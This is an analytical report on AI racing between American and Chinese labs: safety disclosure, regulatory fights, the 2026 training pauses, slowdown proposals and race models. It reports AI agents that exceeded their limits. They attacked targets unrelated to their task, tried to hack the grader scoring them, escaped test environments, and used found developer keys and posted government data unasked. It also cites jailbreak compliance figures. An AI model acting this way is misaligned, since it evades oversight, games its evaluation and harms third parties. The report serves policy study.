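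According to a transcript that appeared online in July 2026, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng told investors that China has too many companies building large models, while the United States has "maybe three", and that three or four Chinese competitors will remain. He also said OpenAI and Anthropic have an advantage in high-quality training data because they started earlier, with more money and chips. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* warns that Liang has not confirmed the recording. If the recording is genuine, it is more revealing than an interview, though he was still trying to persuade investors.

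ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* concludes from the leaked minutes that Liang "doesn't sound like he is racing against time". His researchers reportedly seldom work overtime and spend half their working hours on projects they choose themselves. The dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour meeting. So DeepSeek may be hurrying less than its competitors, but there is no sign it is using the extra time for safety.

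Zhipu described mostly Chinese competitors to investors before its listing. It ranked itself second in China by 2024 revenue from large models, with 6.6% of the market. It identified the other four companies in the top five only by letter, but their founding dates and stock exchanges match iFlytek, Alibaba, SenseTime and Baidu. Zhipu also said it competed internationally. According to CGTN (2026), its chairman, Liu Debing, told Bloomberg TV that China's "hyper-competition" had already pushed prices down, and that charging a seventh of its rivals' prices would help Zhipu abroad.

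The press tended to introduce both newly listed companies as Chinese challengers to OpenAI, as in The Star's *Alibaba, Abu Dhabi back AI startup MiniMax's IPO* (2026). The comparison fits MiniMax because it earned over 70% of its 2025 revenue outside China, where customers can choose an American product instead.

### Registration and release dates

China's rules for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. If a service for the Chinese public could influence public opinion, the provider must assess the service's security and register it with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. A 2024 technical standard for these assessments calls for at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Most of these risks concern what a chatbot might say, such as politically forbidden or discriminatory content, rather than whether it could help someone build a weapon.

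Registration can delay a company's first public chatbot. Baidu presented Ernie Bot in March 2023 but didn't open it to everyone until 31 August, after regulators had approved a first group of services. Zhipu and several others opened theirs at the same time. The companies had all been waiting for the same permission, so their simultaneous launches aren't evidence of a race. The rules weren't final until July, so they can't explain all of Baidu's delay of five and a half months.

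The effect on later models seems to be smaller. DeepSeek added R1 to its chatbot on the day it published the weights. The rules also exempt developers that don't offer their technology to the public in mainland China, so a lab can sell a model abroad before its Chinese service is registered. Registration therefore requires a minimum of testing for services in China but does little to prevent the early release of a dangerous open-weight model.

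### How little the labs publish about safety

The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese developers (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun) released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match a published safety result to only 31 of the models (3.6%), and for only nine (1.1% of the total) was the result available by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters story.

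The count is based on what was published, and the companies may have tested many of the 813 models privately. Some tests took place without a full public record. Companies must assess services before registering them. CAICT, a government-linked research institute, also tested 15 models from three companies in 2025, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that the institute anonymised most of the results it reported. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a model passed, failed or was never tested.

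The 3.6% figure also gives small and old models the same weight as flagships. The share among each company's most capable models would be more informative, as would the equivalent share for American labs. Without those figures, the count shows that Chinese labs seldom publish safety results in time for a launch, but not whether competition is the reason. A lab may not publish results because customers don't ask for them, because regulators already have them, or because it never ran the tests.

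Several Chinese labs took more safety precautions in late 2026 while competing as intensely as ever. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model with outside evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Zhipu carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages, and Alibaba kept its most powerful model closed. DeepSeek, which had released V4 Pro in April, later commissioned an outside assessment of whether the model could escape human control. Thorbecke attributes the change to the debate abroad and growing pressure at home, where officials had announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI.

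### Domestic rivals, the American frontier, chips and the state

Domestic rivalry best explains when Chinese companies cut prices and spend money on users, and it explains at least some launch dates. The evidence is the order of events in May 2024 and Alibaba's holiday launch. Rivalry explains less well how quickly the models improve, since DeepSeek, the lab that others most often had to answer, seems to have paid the least attention to its competitors.

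American models influence what Chinese labs try to build more than when they release it. ChatGPT launched in November 2022, a month after Washington restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes Chinese labs scrambling to develop their own models after these two shocks. American models also show which methods work, which saves followers time. But a lab that is several months behind can't take the lead by launching a week early, so it rarely has a reason to time a release around American labs, though it does have a reason to time one around a Chinese competitor with a similar model.

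Chip shortages mostly slow Chinese labs down. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem had never been money, but bans on shipments of advanced chips. According to the leaked minutes, Huawei has allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies. However, scarcity also rewards efficient designs, and DeepSeek's efficiency made V2's low price possible. Chip shortages may therefore have helped cause the price war, and then helped raise prices again once demand outgrew supply in 2026.

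The state's influence on the pace is the hardest to measure. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a working paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, treats open-weight models and low prices as China's strategy and describes how wide adoption helps developers improve their models. The strategy may suit Beijing even if Beijing didn't design it. Liang gave different reasons for publishing DeepSeek's models, such as earning respect and attracting researchers, and in the leaked transcript he says the government won't give him "a single cent". Officials support the industry in other ways, but their clearest documented effect on release dates was to make companies wait for registration.

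## China as an argument against mandatory safety rules

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in late October 2026, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, so frontier labs test their models largely by choice. A common objection to making these tests mandatory is that the rules would help China. If this objection keeps testing voluntary, a foreign rival can reduce safety work even when it is too far behind to affect any launch date.

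### What the companies asked for in March 2025

In February 2025, the White House invited comments on a plan to keep the United States dominant in AI. OpenAI (2025) replied with 15 pages that refer to China or its ruling party more than 30 times. It warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". It also argued that AI laws passed by American states were helping China because they are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones.

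OpenAI proposed exempting companies from state rules on the security of frontier models if they joined a "purely voluntary" testing partnership with the federal government. As an example of such rules, it cited SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans from the developers of the largest models. The state's governor had vetoed the bill the previous September. OpenAI made a similar argument about copyright, writing that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers can train on anything and American ones cannot.

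Google also wanted Washington to override state laws on frontier models and keep federal evaluations voluntary, but it made its case with hardly any reference to China. Its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) mentions China only twice, both times in a passage about patents. Google refers there to a "global AI competition" and mostly objects that a patchwork of state laws would slow development.

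Meta's main concern was open-weight models. It warned that export controls on them would let Chinese companies like DeepSeek "set the AI standard on which the world builds", according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* reports that Meta also objected to fragmented state rules, arguing that they raise costs and stifle innovation.

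Anthropic (2025) used DeepSeek's R1 model to argue for more testing. It reported that R1 had answered most of the company's questions about making biological weapons, even when the malicious purpose was obvious. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to test any powerful model, foreign or domestic. It added that if evidence showed that AI posed critical risks to national security, developers "should be required" to test for them. It also asked for tighter controls on chip sales to China.

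### The fight over state laws

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI in a large budget bill. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) recounts that supporters warned the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium. The White House then tried an executive order, although OpenAI had acknowledged in a submission that only Congress can override state laws.

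| Date | Proposal | Effect on state laws | New federal duties for labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Moratorium in the House budget bill | Blocked for ten years | None |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Challenged; Colorado's law became the test case | None |
| June 2026 | Draft House bill | Laws on AI development blocked for three years | Audits twice a year |
| September 2026 | Draft Senate bill | Overridden | Duty of care; government could block unsafe models |

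Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the draft House bill. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as the companies the bill would audit, and reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group complained that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators went further. Congress had moved from blocking state rules without replacing them to discussing a federal power to stop a model's release, so fear of China evidently did not rule out mandatory requirements.

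No one seems to have counted how often each side cited China. The clearest examples come from people who wanted to block state laws or limit regulation. Joel Kaplan of Meta said in Axios' *Inside the AI race* that the United States was "not leading by much" and that the Chinese government would remove obstacles for its own companies.

At Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, some speakers cited China as a country that regulates AI too heavily. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of those hearings, quotes a participant who warned against "adopting the Chinese model approach". That view is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's prediction unless China controls what chatbots say more strictly than it tests for dangerous abilities, which is true of its registration rules.

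### Trump's answer in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Altman and Musk publicly agreed. When a reporter asked President Trump about it the next day, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) also reports that he accepted the need for some guardrails without describing any, and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces".

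The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, also wanted "some guardrails" but said that losing the lead to China would threaten national security. In the post that Superville and Tang describe, David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council, told the lab leaders, without mentioning China, that they set the pace and could slow down on their own.

OpenAI made the China argument to the government in March 2025. Eighteen months later, the president used the same argument in response to a request that OpenAI's chief executive supported. The request allowed for competition with China, since Amodei wanted to slow down only as far as the American lead permitted.

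The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, replied that fear of China was pushing safety aside in Washington. Its article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) quotes an industry analyst who said China develops its technology and rules in parallel. The newspaper has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

### Whether rules would slow American labs

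The argument against a safety rule depends on four premises: the rule slows American labs, the delay is large compared with their lead, Chinese labs do not also slow down, and falling behind is worse than the danger the rule would prevent. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that even if there is a race, giving up safety rules would not help a country win it.

Complying with many different state laws must take some work, and a rule that made a lab wait for official approval would delay its launches. But neither OpenAI nor Google estimated how much time they would lose to the state laws. OpenAI did give figures for a different complaint. It said federal security approval for cloud software takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the private sector.

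Abiri argues that well-designed rules can speed up development, because companies waste less time when they know what they will be liable for. Much of the research he cites, including a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness, concerns environmental regulation. This research is an imperfect guide to AI, where a few months may decide who is ahead. A better reason to doubt that mandatory rules would slow American labs is that the leading ones already run many of the tests a law might require. Such a law would delay them little unless it demanded longer tests or a waiting period.

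### How large the delay is compared with the lead

If American labs lead by *L* months and a rule delays each of their releases by *d* months, their lead in released models falls to *L* − *d* and stays there, as long as they can develop the next model while testing the current one. Measurements in late 2026 put the lead at four to seven months, so a one-month test would reduce it to three to six months.

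A rule that slowed research would reduce the American lead more than pre-release tests would, because the lead would keep shrinking every year. If American labs worked at 90% of their previous pace and Chinese labs kept theirs, the lead would shrink by 1.2 months a year, so a four-month lead would last a little over three years. The China argument is therefore stronger against limits on training or research than against pre-release tests.

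Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He concludes that such brief advantages are not worth a permanent loss of safety. But a supporter of deregulation can reply that each month of delay matters more when the lead is small.

American policy can also affect the size of the lead. Anthropic's *2028*, a paper on two possible futures published in May 2026, estimates that American labs were "at least several months ahead". It argues that stricter chip controls and action against distillation might extend the lead to between 12 and 24 months. A one-month test would use up 4% to 8% of a lead that size, compared with 14% to 25% of the lead in late 2026. Anthropic would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors, but its forecast shows that there are ways to protect a lead other than weakening safety rules.

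### Whether Chinese labs would slow down too

This is the best-supported premise. California can't make a lab in Hangzhou test its models, and people can download open weights whatever the law requires of American companies. According to *2028*, only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The paper also cites a CAISI test in which an updated version of DeepSeek R1 complied with 94% of openly harmful requests when a well-known jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

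Chinese labs might slow down somewhat if American ones did. Anthropic says Chinese labs have stayed close partly by distilling American models. If so, delaying American releases would also delay what Chinese labs can copy, and a one-month delay would reduce the American lead by less than a month, though nobody knows how much less. A federal law could also require tests for Chinese models sold in the United States, which would reduce American labs' commercial disadvantage at home but not abroad.

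### Whether falling behind is the greater danger

Anthropic gives the most detailed case that a Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous. It fears that the Chinese government would use the most capable AI to automate repression and strengthen its army. In a paper, it argues that if a Chinese lab had been the first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, Beijing could have used it to find and exploit flaws in American infrastructure before anyone else had such a tool.

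Abiri replies that deregulation makes a country less secure even if it stays ahead. He expects deregulation to increase cyberattacks and AI-generated disinformation first, then to put biological weapons within reach of more groups, and eventually to lead to AI that nobody can control. A lead over China does not protect Americans from an accident with an American model. However, Abiri groups very different measures together, from labels on AI-generated media to screening of DNA orders, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

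A mandatory safety rule is worth having if *qC* > *pH*, where *q* is how much the rule reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe, *C* is the harm of that catastrophe, *p* is how much the rule increases the chance that China takes the lead, and *H* is the harm if it does. The value of *p* depends on the length of the delay, the size of the lead and how Chinese labs react. Someone can believe that *H* is enormous and still support a rule that causes a few weeks' delay, if *p* is small enough. There are no reliable estimates of *p* or *q*, and anyone who expects AI to start improving itself rapidly within months would put *p* higher.

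Anthropic's position is consistent with this reasoning. Anthropic takes a grave view of *H*, yet its *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) called for both strict export controls and transparency standards. Its *2028* warned that a close race could make companies skip prudent tests and make governments reluctant to regulate. Four months later, Trump gave much the same reason for his own reluctance to regulate.

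### Belief and convenience

Several observers think the China argument serves the companies that make it. Platformer points out that OpenAI and Meta cited DeepSeek in support of policies they had lobbied for before DeepSeek was widely known. An analyst at the Eurasia Group, quoted by GZERO Media (2025), called OpenAI's use of Chinese models a "competitive play". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the argument that many who promote the story of a US-China race stand to gain from it, while the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies. Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), says the idea of racing China to superintelligence comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors".

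Others distrust the safety warnings instead. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the big American labs are warning of risks just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial edge. The combination of chip controls and mandatory tests that Anthropic supports would also suit its business.

A company can sincerely hold a belief that it profits from. Musk and Brockman worried about China in private in 2017, long before there were state safety laws for OpenAI to fight. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also quotes an account in which President Biden's senior officials brought up China in every background conversation, whatever they said in public. Private remarks like these are better evidence of sincerity than a submission to the White House, but they don't show that fear of China is why a company opposes a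 particular rule.

Future evidence could help show whether a company sincerely opposes safety rules because of China or just finds the argument convenient. A sincere company should accept more mandatory tests as the American lead grows, and should object least to rules that take almost no time to follow, such as publishing results it already has. It should also support measures against China that cost it money. Chip controls are a good test of this for Nvidia, but a poor one for OpenAI and Anthropic, which buy chips rather than sell them. Companies' internal estimates would be the most useful evidence. If a company's own staff expected a state law to delay launches by several months and named a Chinese lab that could catch up in that time, the argument was probably sincere. It was probably convenient if they expected a delay of two days while the company's lobbyists warned of losing to China.

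## The pauses and slowdown proposals of 2026

American labs slowed down several times in 2026, although Chinese competitors were only months behind. Anthropic withheld a model from the public because of its hacking ability and later postponed a training run. OpenAI halted training twice and cancelled a launch. Each lab acted alone, and most of the slowdowns lasted only weeks. Amodei and Altman also proposed longer slowdowns, which would depend on other companies and governments.

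| Slowdown | Stated cause | Length | What competitors did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, April | Hacking ability | About two months before a similar model went on sale | DeepSeek released V4 Pro |
| OpenAI halts some training, summer | Break-in at Hugging Face | Two weeks | Moonshot and Anthropic had both released new models in July |
| OpenAI halts training and evaluation, 20 September | A model escaped its test environment | 11 days | No matching pause known |
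| OpenAI cancels the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra | Failed safety tests | GPT-6.2 Astra was out by mid-November | Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro; Anthropic set a record on Epoch's index |
| Anthropic postpones its next training run, November | More time for security and alignment | At least six weeks | Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's latest gains |

### Claude Mythos Preview

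In April, Anthropic cited a leap in Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability and gave the model only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) partly supports Anthropic's claim. It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped, putting it about seven months ahead of trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

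On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The public therefore waited about two months. Anthropic kept developing models during that time, since it launched Opus 5 in July.

No Chinese lab was close enough to make this wait pointless. DeepSeek's V4 Pro came out in April, but CAISI judged it eight months behind the American frontier, and Kimi K3 did not come out until July. Anthropic accepted the greater risk that an American competitor would release something comparable during those two months.

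### OpenAI's pauses and cancelled launch

OpenAI paused some training because it had lost control of its own models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reports that during the break-in at Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. ABC News reported the pause on 18 August in *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Axios reported a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts.

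Despite the security upgrades that followed, agents escaped a secure test environment again on the weekend of 19 and 20 September, Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*. OpenAI later said its next pause began on 20 September, but the public learned of it only about five days after it started. By then OpenAI had also disclosed several incidents from the summer. In one, its agents found developer keys on a Department of Education website and used them to collect data that turned out to be public. In another, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked.

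OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and said it expected to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It restarted on 1 October and now runs its frontier training without live internet access.

These pauses show that a leading lab could stop despite competition. But 11 days is only 5% to 9% of a lead of four to seven months, so OpenAI risked little against Chinese labs, though it risked more against Anthropic and Google. OpenAI also had strong reasons to stop that were unrelated to pacing, because lawmakers were already pressing the industry to slow down and another break-in could have been far more damaging. Since OpenAI paused after its containment failed, its decision does not show that it would pause as a precaution.

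The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint because OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to sell. However, Epoch AI published tests of the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, so OpenAI was probably without a new flagship for only weeks.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation. His second was the Hugging Face incident, which had convinced him that a more capable swarm that behaved no better could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

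Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. In 2026 he believed an extra year or two of alignment research, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that companies take enough time to align and safeguard each model and that outsiders confirm they had, but he did not propose halting training.

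His plan has three steps, each aimed at a different obstacle.

- **Embedded evaluators.** A lab that slows down cannot see whether its competitors are doing the same. Amodei wanted each frontier lab to give an outside team, such as METR, the kind of access an employee has. The team would check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training methods as well as finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.
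- **Coordination among democracies.** A lab that slows down alone can lose its place to a domestic rival. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments' help where the law stood in the way.
- **Global coordination.** Even if all American labs slowed down, Chinese ones could continue. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify that the other was complying.

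*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic offered its evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found. Altman promised the same access at OpenAI that day. He agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI had been discussing pacing intensively for weeks. Musk wrote only "Dario is right". *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter on the essays, adds that Hassabis and Microsoft's Nadella also agreed within hours, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dissented.

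Altman specifically promised to admit evaluators, which a lab can do on its own. Nobody committed to a particular pace of development. Evaluators can make a future agreement easier to trust, but they don't stop a lab from developing models as fast as before.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A lab can slow down on its own for any reason, but if two competitors agree to slow down together, customers wait longer for better products, and a court may see the agreement as similar to a cartel's limit on production.

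Concern for safety does not necessarily make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that they could ban competitive bidding because price competition led to unsafe work.

The antitrust risk is greatest for a lab that would pause only if others did too. Lawfare quotes a market-leading lab that expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other frontier developers did so "in a verifiable manner". This condition makes commercial sense because it protects the lab from losing its position, but a plaintiff can read it as an invitation to make a deal. Lawfare's article argues that uncertainty about antitrust law already discourages labs from cooperating on safety, and that the problem is most severe for a coordinated pause.

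Amodei wanted the US government to grant a narrow waiver for certain safety discussions, which officials would not have to join. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a law. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI business of Musk's SpaceX. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs present Amodei's essay as an offer to slow down and Altman's reply as acceptance. They argue that the request for a waiver proves the companies knew the legal risk, and that going ahead without one proves intent. They want a court order and triple damages.

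The case rests almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and they don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. The case's main weakness is that saying the industry should slow down is different from agreeing to do it. The companies could have spent those weeks discussing how to contain models without discussing release dates. But even a weak lawsuit can make a company's lawyers more cautious about the next meeting.

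Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust waiver a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Most antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce asked in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An American waiver would also leave the companies exposed to European competition law. Constantin notes that the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004 and offers comparable protection only for sustainability standards set by competitors.

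A law that required every lab to slow down would largely avoid this problem, since the companies would be obeying Congress instead of an agreement among themselves. Labs would also no longer have to guess what the others would do.

### The White House Accord

President Trump opposed a slowdown. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that on 14 September he called the idea a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Later that month, after meeting Xi Jinping, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

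Trump did support voluntary promises. On 29 September, while OpenAI's training was still paused, he and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* places Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia at the meeting. The companies promised four layers of oversight, which appear to be internal controls, internal audits, external audits and board supervision. Amodei says the Accord advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

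Kanchwala points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the Accord has no legal force, although the White House was considering making it binding. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of the four layers limits how fast a lab may develop new models. An auditor can confirm that a company follows its own safety rules even if those rules allow it to move at full speed.

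The Trump administration cooperated more with China than its rhetoric suggested. At their September meeting, Trump and Xi agreed to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety. Amodei welcomed the American steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline can help contain an accident, but it does not commit either country to slow down.

### Amodei's November proposals

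In his second essay, of 30 November, Amodei asks Congress to impose most of the measures that the companies could not safely agree on among themselves. Frontier labs would have to assess risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would work inside every frontier lab. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if it posed an unacceptable danger to the public.

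Two of the five principles would limit speed directly. The government would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Labs would also have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successor, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days. Researchers could still use older models during that time, so their work would continue more slowly. Amodei aims to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

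Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. During those two weeks, its staff may use a new model for safety and security work, but not to make future models more capable. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better classifiers for detecting misuse. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.

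Anthropic took the most visible step when it delayed pre-training for its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no particular security incident or concern prompted the delay. This makes it the best example of slowing down as a precaution, since OpenAI's two training pauses both followed incidents.

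Amodei cited domestic rivals to show that six weeks was a real sacrifice, writing that American frontier companies were "rarely more than a few months apart". According to Parekh, he put the American lead over China at rarely more than six to 12 months, somewhat longer than in most measurements from 2026. Constantin notes that a day earlier, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in Gemini's abilities.

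Anthropic imposed a 14-day wait on itself but wanted the law to impose 60 to 90 days on everyone, which also suggests how far it is willing to go alone. Fear of competitors may not fully explain the difference, because Amodei described the shorter period as a trial that might grow.

### How much time these measures would gain

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives the most detailed estimates. The group's model predicts that a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, applied from January 2027 to every improvement in an AI model, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up throughout, would postpone the first by about two weeks and the second by about four.

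The six-week delay in pre-training would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company can presumably start in January with better methods than it had in November. These estimates are medians of very uncertain forecasts, but they suggest that delaying one training run matters much less than limiting how labs use their best models.

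### OpenAI's capability limits

Altman and Greg Brockman published a proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They wanted labs to agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

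Labs would need a common measure of ability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model assigns probability *pᵢ* to the *i*-th of *N* tokens that actually occur, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*).

A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

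Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate and published the company's perplexity figures on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. But he argued that the measure misses much of a model's capabilities and is easy to game. It would also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at completing tasks without improving its prediction of ordinary text. A lab could then stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

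OpenAI's plan requires the labs to agree, so it could raise the same antitrust problem as Amodei's proposed coordination among democracies. Anthropic's waiting period is easier to supervise, because an evaluator inside the company could check which model its researchers were using.

### The critics

Some critics doubt the motives of the companies that want to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece about an earlier essay by Amodei, argues that his warnings conveniently hurt his competitors.

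Amodei gave such critics some support by writing that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice "commercial advantage". If every lab slows down equally, the leader stays ahead. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the November delay, and Parekh puts the early gain at about 8%. One day's trading is weak evidence of the cause, but this case does not support the claim that shareholders always punish a slower lab. The charge of self-interest fits the unilateral steps less well, since Anthropic's competitors could continue while it waited.

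Others think Anthropic is doing too little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that the company is racing to superintelligence so that it can also lead a race to the top, and that this encourages others to do both. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. Lifland supports the embedded evaluators but thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international agreement.

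Trump's objection that a slowdown would give China an advantage is stronger the longer the slowdown lasts. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers that the United States leads by enough to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. He supports three bills to tighten export controls, including the Chip Security Act.

Those controls may reassure American officials, but they make it harder to win Chinese support for Amodei's global step. He wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States continues to deny it advanced chips, which a Chinese official could reasonably see as containment. The *Global Times* had already complained in September of American fearmongering over China.

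## What models and experiments say about racing

Formal models can vary how close a rival is, the number of rivals and the size of the prize one at a time. None of the studies described here measures a real lab, and their results come from assumed payoffs or from volunteers playing games for a few pounds. The studies are useful mainly for showing which facts about a rival ought to matter.

Most of the models rest on a similar calculation. Suppose that finishing a month sooner raises a lab's chance of winning a prize Π by *w*, and raises the chance of a catastrophe by *c*. If the lab would lose *S* in a catastrophe, it gains by speeding up when

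*w*Π > *cS*.

A larger prize raises the left side directly. A close rival usually increases *w*, because a month may determine who wins. The effect of additional rivals depends on the model.

### Racing to the precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagine *n* teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The teams also feel enmity *e* towards one another. At *e* = 0 they don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad for them as a disaster.

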